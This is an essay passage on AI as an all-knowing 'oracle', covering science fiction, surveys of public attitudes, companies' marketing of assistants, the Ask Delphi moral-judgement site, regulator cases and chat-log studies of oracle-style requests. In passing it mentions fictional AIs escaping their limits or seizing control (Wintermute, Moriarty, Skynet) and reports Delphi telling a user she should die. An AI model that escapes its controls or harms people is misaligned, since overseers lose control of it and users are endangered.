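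Two Star Trek episodes are about the ship's computer failing. In "Court Martial" (1967), the computer's log appears to prove that Captain Kirk caused a crewman's death, and the court is inclined to believe the log over Kirk. His first officer, Spock, then plays chess against the computer and keeps winning. Because he programmed it himself, he should have managed a draw at best, so he concludes that someone has tampered with its memory. Spock's test is better than Croesus's tortoise test because it shows a fault in the same system that produced the disputed record. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), from the sequel series, the problem is a badly worded request. An engineer wants a detective game for Data, an android who is playing Sherlock Holmes, and asks the computer for an opponent who can defeat Data when he should have said Holmes. The computer creates a conscious Professor Moriarty,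 who takes control of the ship.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the computer again has a head, a platinum and enamel bust studded with pearls and lapis lazuli that speaks through tiny organ pipes. A rich family uses it as a terminal for their computer system. An artificial intelligence called Wintermute can escape the limits on it only if someone speaks a password to the head. Wintermute's makers have ensured that it can never know the password, so here the machine depends on a human for the answer.

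### What people remember

These stories all feature a machine that answers questions, but AI in fiction often has other roles. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
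| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
| Power over others | Machines that rebel |

None of the pairs is about getting answers, although a machine that fulfils desires could presumably answer questions too. The oracle may therefore be a smaller part of what people absorb from fiction than a list of famous examples implies. The novelist L. R. Lam does recognise the type, and in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* mentions the "omniscient god" and the temptress as familiar ways of writing AI.

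Few people seem to think first of a fictional question-answering machine when they think about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. Thirty-five people named the Terminator films or Skynet, the computer in those films that tries to exterminate humanity. Ten named HAL, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and five named *Star Trek*, some of them thinking of the android Data. Far more people, 554, simply mentioned robots. This is a narrow measure, though, because a person can learn from a film to expect computers to be right without remembering the film.

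People mention fiction much more in longer interviews. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest. Fifty brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had referred to it. The ideas also reach people who haven't seen the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said.

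Vicsek and Pinter asked the students separately what they could imagine and what they thought would happen. The students described machine uprisings easily and in detail, while their good futures were mostly vague or domestic, with robots that wash the dishes. But few expected an uprising. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, six dismissed it entirely, and most thought it exaggerated real problems. Similarly, someone may be able to describe an all-knowing computer in detail without believing that one exists. The interviews were about the distant future of AI, so they don't show whether the students accepted a chatbot's answers without checking them.

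Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The later students relied less on films and more on their own use of AI. The two groups were different people, so the comparison can't prove that using AI caused the change, but it is a plausible explanation. Some of the later students thought their experience had shown them where the films exaggerated. Others found the films more believable because a machine could already talk so fluently.

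### Does fiction change expectations?

Several surveys have found that people who see more fictional machines think differently about real ones. *Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019), the closest of these to the oracle question, reports interviews with 13 students and an online survey of 433 people. Survey respondents with more experience of robots in the media expected real robots to be more skilled. Those who knew more fictional robots they saw as bad were more likely to expect robots to become a threat. Horstmann and Krämer write that media experience leads to high expectations, but the survey is correlational, and people who already expect a lot from robots may choose to watch more of them.

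The same problem affects research on fear. Robert Pintér's Hungarian review of research on science fiction, AI and robots, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), describes two large American surveys. In the first, of 1,541 people in 2015, Liang and Lee found that those who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of robots and AI, after allowing for demographic differences. In the second, of 1,000 people in 2013, Young and Carpenter found that heavy consumers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more opposed than viewers of *Star Trek*. The films may have caused this difference, or the two audiences may already have held different views.

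Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again six months later, which gave them a slightly better test of whether viewing came before changes in opinion. Heavy viewers of science fiction did not move further than other people who started with the same view, as they should have if science fiction changes opinions. Each step up in viewing went with a change of 0.02 points in support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Heavy viewers who also followed technology news became more favourable than others, and those who often talked about technology became less so, but these and one other combination together explained less than 1% of the differences in later attitudes. However, six months is a short time to detect the effect of films that people have watched since childhood.

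Only an experiment can separate a film's effect from the traits of the people who choose to watch it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. One group watched *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. The other watched a science fiction film of similar length and quality with no robots in it. Afterwards, the first group reported a clearer idea of what care robots could do than the second group did, with a difference of a full point on a five-point scale. Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.97 points.

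This is a large, demonstrated effect of fiction, but Appel and colleagues asked people how clear their idea was and did not test whether it was correct. A film about an imaginary robot made students feel that they understood a technology that hardly any of them could have encountered. Their willingness to use such a robot rose by only 0.16 points, and with so few participants the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds. The researchers also report that a clearer idea indirectly made students more willing to use a robot, by making robots feel more relevant to their own lives. But the students weren't randomly assigned to find robots clearer or more relevant, so this evidence is again correlational.

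Other experiments suggest that people take some beliefs from fiction, but selectively. Appel and colleagues describe work by Rapp and others in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was fantastical than when it was set in ordinary life. In an experiment that Brewer and colleagues summarise, people supported AI most after reading about its benefits alongside pictures of friendly robots, and least after reading about its dangers alongside pictures of villains such as Skynet. Because the text and pictures reinforced each other, the result can't be attributed to fiction alone.

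Pintér concludes that science fiction's effects on the public are complex and depend heavily on context. Most of the work he reviews measures fear or support, which differ from trust in an answer. A person can fear a computer because she thinks it is never wrong. To test the oracle archetype directly, researchers could show one group scenes of an infallible computer and another group scenes of an unreliable one, then give both the same chatbot with some errors planted in its answers. If the first group accepted more errors, fiction would have caused over-trust. None of the studies described here did this.

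Fiction could also affect users indirectly, through the people who build the systems, but this is also hard to prove. The Computer History Museum's article about Leinster's story acknowledges that direct influences of science fiction on technology are hard to find, and that it is much easier to find people whose love of science began with fiction. Engineers and novelists could also reach the same idea separately. Alan Turing may be an example, as nothing suggests that he had read Leinster's story. In November 1946, eight months after it appeared, newspapers reported that he expected people to be able to question a machine as easily as they question each other, according to Oxford University Press (2018).

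An explicit reference to science fiction is better evidence of its influence than a resemblance. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device. She calls this "slightly terrifying". Technology companies have also named the *Star Trek* computer as a model for their assistants.

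## How have companies presented AI assistants as sources of answers?

The website Ask Jeeves opened fully to the public on 1 June 1997. Most search engines at the time were designed for keywords, but Ask Jeeves invited people to type questions in ordinary English, a format that TechRadar sees as a forerunner of today's chatbots. Its mascot was Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories. A valet is a humbler figure than an oracle, and the company chose him so that people would feel at ease asking any kind of question.

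According to Live Science's *You Can Ask, Just Don't Ask Jeeves*, Ask Jeeves's question-and-answer approach never worked as the engineers had envisioned, and managers came to see the butler as a burden because he reminded people of it. The company retired him in 2006 and operated as Ask.com until 1 May 2026. Its farewell statement, quoted by Tom's Hardware, still described its business as "answering the world's questions".

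IBM entered its computer Watson in the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where it beat two of the show's greatest champions in February 2011. The broadcast showed Watson's leading candidate answers with a confidence score for each, and Watson didn't buzz in when its confidence was too low. It answered a clue about American cities with "Toronto", followed by five question marks. Viewers could see that Watson was very good but sometimes uncertain, whereas chatbots seldom show their users similar scores.

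Apple launched Siri later that year as a voice assistant that would get things done. It answered questions like an oracle, but it also sent messages and set reminders, which made it partly a genie.

### Star Trek as a business plan

Google and Amazon took their model from television. In 2011 Amit Singhal, who led Google's work on search rankings, described his ideal search engine in *The Science Fiction Behind Search*. It would guide him through the day, telling him to take the subway because the streets were closed, reminding him his wife's birthday was in two weeks and letting him know she wanted an iPad. A year later Google launched the Knowledge Graph, a database of more than 500 million people, places and things with 3.5 billion facts about them. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* describes it as a "baby step" towards the *Star Trek* computer.

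Google's Amit Singhal told Slate (2013) that the Star Trek computer was "the ideal that we're aiming to build". A Slate journalist who often interviewed Google's staff had long assumed that such talk was marketing, but Singhal said his team brought up the computer when they discussed improvements. For instance, Captain Kirk never takes out a keyboard to ask a question, so Google had to get better at recognising speech. However, Singhal was also promoting the product, and a search company whose users were moving to phones would probably have worked on speech anyway.

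Amazon executives have compared Alexa to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*. Inverse's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Says 'Star Trek' Inspired Alexa and Echo* reports that Bezos pretended to be the computer as a child and wanted the Echo, the speaker that introduced Alexa, to become like it in the long term. According to VentureBeat, Amazon's head of devices, David Limp, called the ship's computer Alexa's "north star". Owners can set an Echo to respond to the word "computer" (Fortune, 2017). Amazon's chief technology officer made the comparison again for a new version of the assistant in All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025).

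The companies extended the computer's role from supplying facts to giving advice. A Google engineering director, asked by Slate's journalist how voice search would develop, imagined someone asking where to have dinner and getting a restaurant chosen to suit their tastes. Rohit Prasad, in an interview that Amazon published when he took over the Alexa business, recalled the fictional computer as "all-knowing" and said he wanted Alexa to be an assistant, adviser and companion. His example of expert advice was more modest, in that Alexa might point out that someone had left the thermostat at 72 degrees in an empty house.

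### A PhD in every subject

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, with a list of its faults. By August 2025, when the company launched GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was comparing its models to people with different levels of education. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him as saying that GPT-3 felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was the first that felt like "a PhD-level expert". Pique Newsmagazine reported that at the launch event he promised an expert "in anything, any area you need, on demand". Fox Business' *OpenAI GPT‑5 is here* reports that he offered a whole team of them "in your pocket".

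Altman's comparison to someone with a PhD sounds more restrained than "all-knowing" because a single PhD is an ordinary human achievement. But he added "in anything", and no human has a doctorate in every subject. The comparison also leaves out much of what makes experts trustworthy. Doctoral students have to defend a thesis to examiners who can ask how they know, and good experts say when a question is outside their field. Altman was mostly describing what the conversation feels like, and it can feel like talking to an expert even when the answers are unreliable.

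Some people in the industry objected at once. IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner* quotes PJ Hagerty, who promotes AI for IBM, as saying that GPT-5 "does not" talk like a legitimate PhD-level expert. IBM competes with OpenAI for business customers, and later models have overtaken the one Hagerty was judging. OpenAI avoided the issue on its own page for those customers, *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), by calling GPT-5 its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet", which compares it only with OpenAI's earlier models.

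Competitors have described their products in similar ways. Perplexity calls its product an "answer engine" rather than a search engine, although it links to its sources beside the answers. Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Grok in 2023 as a chatbot modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, meant to answer almost anything and even suggest what to ask. In the novel, the Guide is an electronic reference book that contains many errors. A month before Altman's remarks about GPT-5, Musk said that on academic questions Grok 4 was better than PhD level in every subject.

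On 29 September 2026 Altman announced personal assistant agents called "dots", which Fortune describes as rivals to Meta's Muse. With these agents, companies are again selling AI that carries out requests, like a genie, as well as AI that answers questions, like an oracle.

### Boxes, voices and sparkles

People's everyday use of these products probably matters more than a launch speech that most of them never hear. ChatGPT's users type into a box labeled "Ask anything". The box looks the same whether the question is about the capital of Peru or someone's marriage, so it doesn't show users that the first answer will be far more reliable than the second.

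When Google asked more than 100 people to note what they wanted to know throughout the day, their questions included "Why does my tooth hurt?", "Why are men jerks?" and why a dog behaved differently around its owner than around the owner's girlfriend. A Slate journalist who took part recognized that such questions might rest on false premises or have no answer, but concluded that a real *Star Trek* computer would have to master them. It could also question the premise or ask for details, as a sensible friend would.

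Singhal admired the fictional computer for giving "exactly the right answer, one right answer", whereas a search engine gave a list of links. One answer is better for a fact such as an actor's height, but on a disputed question a list shows that sources disagree and lets the user choose among them. The Knowledge Graph kept some of that choice by letting someone who searched for "taj mahal" pick the monument or the musician. But Google decided which facts to display partly by counting what other people had searched for, so the prominent facts were popular ones and not necessarily the most important. A chatbot writes the answer itself, and its user may never see the alternatives.

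Voice assistants almost have to give a single answer, because few people would listen to a device read out ten links. A synthetic voice also tends to sound equally composed whether it is right or wrong, whereas a person who is guessing often hesitates. Amazon's designers want the technology to be unobtrusive. All Things Distributed quotes the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who thought that the most profound technologies disappear into everyday life. That aim suits a light switch, but when a device that answers questions fades into the background, users can also lose sight of where its answers come from.

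The sparkle, a small cluster of four-pointed stars, is now a common sign for AI features. It seems to appeal to magic, and some designers intended it to. Gali Erez of the website builder Wix told Fast Company Middle East that she liked its sense of "AI magic" and that a more technical icon would have seemed less approachable. Quartz's *Companies like Spotify, Google, OpenAI, and Zoom are using emoji to make* cites an emoji lexicographer who says people have used sparkles to express excitement and magic. Dan Saffer, who teaches human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, instead attributes the icon's spread to companies copying each other for fear of missing out.

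*All That Sparkles Is AI*, by Google researchers Pozos and Schmidt, reports that Google products used nearly 100 versions of the sparkle icon in 2024. Across several studies with 2,000 people in eight countries, users recognised that the icon stood for AI but had no consistent idea of what AI meant. In a travel search, they cared about whether they could trust the information. "I only care if it's right," one said. A separate study by the design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, quoted in The Digital Insider's *The Proliferation and Problem of the ✨ Sparkles ✨ Icon*, found that people thought the icon meant something special but disagreed widely about what. The sparkle therefore seems to work as a label, and neither account reports that it makes people expect superhuman knowledge.

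A few AI names come from myth. Muse refers to the Greek goddesses who inspired poets, and *Mythos*, which Anthropic uses for a line of its models, is Greek for a story or myth. But Watson was the surname of IBM's early leader, Claude is an ordinary first name, and "ChatGPT" is mostly a technical abbreviation. ChatGPT still became the best-known chatbot, so people don't need a mythical name to start asking a machine for advice.

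### The case of Ask Delphi

Ask Delphi, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) site for moral questions, combined most of these devices. Visitors could describe any situation, and the site replied with a short verdict such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". AI2's newsletter *December 2021* (2021) presented the system as "a first step toward machine morality" and gave mowing the lawn at 3 a.m. as an example of what it could judge.

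The research team wanted to know whether a model could learn people's moral judgements from examples, so that other AI systems might one day behave more acceptably. They trained the model on 1.7 million judgements from paid online workers. GeekWire reports that its verdicts matched human norms 92.1% of the time in the lab and a little over 80% in public use. These figures measure agreement with the people who checked the answers, so they don't show that the answers were morally right.

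Members of the public quickly found flaws in the system. *Can a machine learn morality?* (Metz, 2021) recounts that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save others. The system said no when killing would save one person, yes when it would save 100, and no again when it would save 101. Its answers also depended heavily on wording. *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit to offer* (The Verge, 2021) describes how adding "if it makes everyone happy" could get the system to approve of anything, including genocide. In a more worrying case, a software developer asked whether she should die so as not to burden her friends and family, and the system said that she should.

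Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, also objected to the name, as The Verge had. They worried that someone who asked a sincere question might get a plausible answer, see no flaws and credit the "hyperbolically named moral oracle" with some authority, whereas people who tried to break the system soon learned its limits.

Yejin Choi, who led AI2's Delphi project, told GeekWire that it was "an irrational response" to see the system as a new moral authority. She compared training it to teaching a child right from wrong, which doesn't give the child authority over anyone. The comparison fits the research better than the website, which answered strangers' moral questions under the name of a famous oracle and began its early replies with "Delphi says". GeekWire's reporter was impressed by the system but also blamed AI2's presentation of it for the misunderstanding.

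Renaming the site wouldn't have met every objection, because the verdicts themselves also drew criticism. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the researchers' paper, disputes their claim that the system only described people's moral views. It argues that a model which generates moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, and points out that the researchers' own plan for such a system ended with a stage called "Judge".

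Within weeks, AI2 changed how it presented Delphi. It replaced "Delphi says" with "Delphi speculates", added a disclaimer warning people not to use the output as advice, and made visitors tick three boxes before they could ask anything. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the team's journal paper, describes a system trained "to predict the moral judgements of US participants" and states that the judgements it learned from came mainly from educated, white Americans. That description would have given the first visitors a much better idea of what they were consulting.

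The 3 million queries are weak evidence that people treated the site as an authority. Many came from visitors trying to trip it up, and AI2's researchers admitted they were surprised by how hard people tried. Each answer also came with a link for sharing it on Twitter, which gave visitors a reason to seek absurd replies.

### Models that few people may use

Companies sometimes announce a model but withhold it from the public. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that organisations responsible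 for important programs needed time to fix them first, and it gave selected organisations access to do so.

An announcement of this kind can create mystique, whatever the motive. People hear that a machine has extraordinary powers, but hardly anyone can ask it a question and see it fail. Delphi was also hard to reach, and its reputation spread through stories that most listeners couldn't check. Critics suspect that companies welcome the publicity, and a company that sells AI does benefit when people believe its models are powerful.

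A company's warning that its model is dangerous can be true even if the warning also benefits the company. A drug company that restricts a potent medicine also advertises its potency, and the restriction may still be right. The best way to tell a warning from a boast is to look for claims that outsiders can check. If a model has found a flaw in a program, the people who maintain the program can confirm it and publish a repair, but they can't check a remark that the model is frighteningly clever. Even confirmed flaws would show only that the model is good at computer security. Someone who concludes from them that it must also understand her marriage is treating it as an oracle because of unrelated evidence.

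### What companies say to lower expectations

The same companies tell users not to rely on their products too much. OpenAI warned in its 2022 launch post for ChatGPT that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and Altman said soon afterwards that it would be a mistake to rely on it for anything important. Under ChatGPT's text box, OpenAI tells users that the chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check important information, and other chatbots carry similar notices. Microsoft has collected examples of interfaces that do more, including Google's Gemini, which cites sources and helps users double-check its response, and an AI answer that begins "I'm not sure, but…".

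When developers release new models, they also publish long technical documents that report test results and known failures in far more detail than advertisements do. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy has barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

Companies often praise their assistants and caution users about them at the same time. DIGIT reports that when OpenAI launched its "PhD-level expert", it also said that ChatGPT does not replace medical professionals, and called it a partner that could help people interpret information and prepare for appointments. The praise and the caution are compatible, but the praise is more memorable because the chief executive gives it in a phrase that fits a headline, while the caution tends to appear in small type or in a document that few customers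 open. Disclaimers also help protect a company when something goes wrong, so they may be useful to it even if users ignore them. Design experiments could test whether disclaimers change what users do.

### When regulators object

American regulators have acted against some exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees investment firms, announced a settlement with an adviser called Delphia. The firm had told clients it used AI and their personal data to predict which companies were about to succeed. The Commission found that Delphia didn't have the capabilities it claimed, and the firm paid a $225,000 penalty.

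Later that year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, brought a case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell past subscribers about the limits of its service. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53% accurate in independent testing on general writing, little better than chance.

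All of these companies were small, and each had made a claim specific enough to check. It would be harder to bring a case against Altman's promise of a PhD-level expert in anything. He said only that using GPT-5 was *like* talking to such an expert, and American law generally tolerates vague praise that no reasonable customer would take as fact. The DoNotPay case suggests that a company claiming its AI can do a particular professional's work may have to show that it compared the AI's work with the professional's.

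## How many people see or use AI as an oracle?

People may not believe a company that calls its assistant all-knowing. Researchers have to ask people how they see AI and read their prompts to learn how they use it. Views and use can differ, because someone who thinks of AI as just a calculator may still ask it whether to leave her husband.

### What people compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They surveyed roughly 1,000 people a month online between May 2023 and August 2024, with a few gaps, and discarded 276 replies that closely resembled ChatGPT's own. That left 11,790 valid metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20, which covered about 90% of the replies.

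| Share of replies | Metaphors |
|---|---|
| 10% | Tool, brain |
| 9% | Search engine |
| 8% | Assistant, robot |
| 7% | Computer |
| 5% | Library, future shaper |
| 4% | Genie, mirror, child |
| 3% | Synthesizer, teacher |
| 2% | Friend, lifeform, animal, unexplored realm |
| 1% | God, folklore character |
| 0.5% | Thief |

The "god" group contains 141 replies, such as "AI is like a God because It knows everything". The "genie" group, which includes wizards and fortune tellers, contains 498. Together they make up 5.4% of the metaphors, but this is a poor estimate of how many people see AI as an oracle. Some of the genies only grant wishes, while a professor who "always has the answer" is in the teacher group. The magic mirror from *Snow White* is in the mirror group, but the person who chose it did so because it gives answers that can be vague, which makes it more like the oracle at Delphi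 than most of the genies are.

"God" became more common during the study, as did "friend", "teacher" and "assistant", while "computer" and "search engine" became rarer. The researchers used software to score how warm, human-like and competent each metaphor made AI sound. Warmth rose by 41% and human-likeness by 34%, but competence fell by 8%. If the public had increasingly seen AI as all-knowing, the competence score should have risen too. But the survey ended in August 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

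To measure trust, the researchers asked the same people whether they believed AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people. They then estimated how each metaphor was related to trust, allowing for age, gender, ethnicity and experience with AI. "God" had the largest positive association of the 20, just ahead of "brain", but the association was only 0.16 points on a five-point scale. "Thief" was associated with 0.60 points less trust, and "genie" had no significant association. The estimates also allow for how warm and competent each metaphor sounds, so they leave out any extra trust that comes from thinking of a god as kind and capable.

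"God" was more closely related to willingness to use AI, at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. This scale averaged answers to several questions, including whether people would depend on decisions made by AI, so it is closer to a measure of deference than the trust scale is. But it measures what people expected to do, and those who already liked AI may have chosen grander comparisons. The survey also can't show whether participants trusted AI too much, because it didn't compare their trust with how reliable AI was. The participants were unusually well educated, with about two-thirds holding at least a bachelor's degree, and hardly any were over 65.

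Most people now seem to think of AI in more ordinary terms. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. In the 2020 survey by Brewer and colleagues, more than a quarter had mentioned robots alone. The questions differed, since Pew asked for a type of AI and the earlier survey asked for anything that came to mind, but it would be natural for people who use a chatbot every week to think of it before the Terminator. Pew's list of common answers has no category for gods or oracles, though 16% gave answers that fitted none of its categories.

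### What people say they use it for

In the same Pew survey, 49% of adults said they use chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Pew then asked these users about particular purposes.

| Purpose | All adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
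| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

Pew found that 10% of Americans use chatbots for "emotional support or advice". In October 2026 Fortune published an article by Keane and Tewari under a headline that used this figure to claim that one in ten Americans are "reviving the pagan practice of prophecy". The article itself doesn't make that claim, but it cites Pew for the finding that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or companionship, which merges two questions that Pew asked separately. The figure would include someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day and wants only sympathy. Pew's questions about how people use chatbots don't mention prophecy, so we can't tell from the answers how many people want a chatbot to predict their future.

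The medical figure is twice as large and may be more relevant to oracles, since people often consult a doctor for a verdict. But people can want different kinds of help with the same topic. Pew's figure for medical advice would include both someone who asks a chatbot for possible causes of a rash to discuss with her doctor and someone who asks whether she can safely ignore it.

Many people also get answers from AI without using a chatbot. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, more than use chatbots. Among people who don't use chatbots, 45% said a major reason was that they don't trust the chatbots' accuracy.

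One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, a higher share than in any older group, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). In a separate Pew survey in June 2026, about half of adults under 30 said that chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness. These may be different young people, but the two results suggest that using chatbots for support doesn't necessarily mean trusting them.

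### Half of all messages

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but OpenAI can study the messages themselves. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports on research by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard, with a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The HBS AI Institute, a Harvard research group Deming is associated with, describes a sample of about 1.1 million from May 2024 to June 2025. Software classified the messages, and no one on the research team read them.

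The software sorted messages into three broad kinds. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% were "asking", where the user wants information or advice; 40% were "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to carry out a task; and 11% were "expressing". Keane and Tewari cite the 49% as evidence that people increasingly turn to AI for advice.

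Oracle use could be lower or higher than the 49% figure for "Asking." The category includes many questions that have nothing to do with oracles, since it covers the boiling point of water as well as whether to have children. It also leaves out some oracle requests, such as when someone tells ChatGPT to write a message ending a relationship and lets it decide what to say, because the user wants it to do something.

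### Eight ways to ask a personal question

Myra Cheng, who led the metaphor survey, also led *LLMs as Oracles*, an attempt to count oracle requests directly. The researchers divided personal questions into four tasks and, for each, described one role in which the AI supplies the judgment and another in which it helps users reach their own.

| Task | Oracle role | Example | Non-oracle role | Example |
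|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer | "List common reasons for procrastination" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
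| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor | "Can you make my email more concise" |

To avoid overcounting, the researchers left out factual questions, coding, fiction and business writing, along with messages in which users only describe a situation or a feeling. They classed the AI as a Strategist when a user asked for "a good place to start", because the user hadn't asked for one definitive answer.

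The scheme's weakness is that it depends on wording. The same person might type either of the questions about procrastination and want the same reply. The scheme also covers only part of the oracle archetype, since it records that users asked for a verdict but not whether they thought the AI knew more than a human could. Someone who wants a text to get her out of dinner surely doesn't think writing one takes superhuman knowledge. Cheng and colleagues accept that delegating writing isn't oracular in itself, but they included it because a vague request lets the AI decide what goes in the message. They also report their main results without it.

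There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort each one into one of the eight roles or a ninth category for everything else. To check the results, they had two experts independently label 219 messages. Gemini chose the same category as one expert 72% of the time and as the other 74% of the time, compared with 11% expected from random guessing. It agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 between Gemini and one expert, 0.71 between Gemini and the other, and 0.67 between the two experts.

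Gemini did much worse on the Interpreter role. It gave 30 of the test messages this label, but one expert agreed on only 9 of them and the other on 14. It seems to have labeled messages by topic. For example, it chose Interpreter for "Do you think our relationship will be better", which both experts assigned to Evaluator because they read it as a request for a prediction. Some of these errors don't change the total number of oracle requests, because Evaluator is also an oracle role. Of the 120 messages that Gemini counted as oracle requests of any kind, each expert agreed on 94.

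### What the public logs contain

Cheng and colleagues applied the classifier to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the 60,376 English messages that had some personal or subjective element, and Gemini assigned 18% of these to one of the eight roles. The percentage would be lower for the whole collection. They also used ThoughtTrace, a set of 8,526 messages that 1,058 people sent to a range of newer models, and Gemini assigned 38% of those to a role.

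In both WildChat and ThoughtTrace, people who wanted to understand someone or judge something asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time. When people were choosing what to do, oracle requests made up 44% of messages in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace. For personal writing, the figures were 56% and 52%.

The 90% is less alarming than it sounds, because people normally ask each other for verdicts too. They ask a friend "Was I rude?" and hardly ever ask for the considerations involved. In the researchers' experiment, participants also made oracle requests to partners labelled as human, though fewer than to partners labelled as AI. A better sign that people treat AI as an oracle would be that they ask it for verdicts more than they ask each other, or more than they used to.

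WildChat provides little evidence that oracle use was growing. Over its 14 months, oracle requests didn't rise significantly as a share of either personal questions or all messages. When the researchers removed the two writing roles, oracle requests did rise as a share of the personal questions that remained. Among personal questions, requests for interpretation and evaluation became more common and requests for strategies became rarer, although the rise in evaluation was no longer significant when the researchers gave each user equal weight. Heavy users are also overrepresented in WildChat, and they may not behave like everyone else.

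ThoughtTrace covers too short a period to show a trend, but it includes details about its users. Men made more oracle requests than women, people aged 34 or under made more than older people, and people who used AI at least once a week made more than those who used it less often. When the researchers considered all these traits together, only age and gender clearly mattered. They found no significant differences by level of education.

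### Four years of donated messages

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of people's chat histories by Cheng and colleagues. They looked for Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations with an AI. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. Participants uploaded their histories to a website, where Gemini labelled each message, and then shared only the labels and dates with the researchers. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, of which 30,645 were personal questions or requests that fitted one of the eight roles.

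Among these personal messages, the ratio of oracle requests to other messages grew by 40% a year (an odds ratio of 1.40). If half of someone's personal messages were oracle requests in one year, about 58% would be in the next. The researchers compared each person's messages with their own earlier ones, so the arrival of new users can't explain the rise.

Whether oracle use grew still depends on what one compares it with.

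| Measure | Change per year, within each person |
|---|---|
| Oracle requests as a share of personal messages | Odds up 40% |
| Oracle requests as a share of all messages | Odds up 9%, not statistically significant |
| The same, without the writing roles | Odds up 30% |
| Number of oracle requests | 2.27 times as many |
| Number of all messages | 2.02 times as many |

The first two rows can both be true, though they look inconsistent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a woman sends 1,000 messages in a year, of which 240 are personal, and 120 of those are oracle requests. The next year she sends 2,000 messages, of which 400 are personal, and 240 of those are oracle requests. Oracle requests have risen from 50% to 60% of her personal messages, but they are still 12% of everything she sends because her other messages have also doubled.

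Ghost-writing accounts for part of the difference. The odds that a message asked the AI to write something personal roughly halved each year, which offset growth in requests for decisions and interpretations. Readers who don't count ghost-writing as oracle use have reason to prefer the third row, where oracle requests made up a growing share of all messages.

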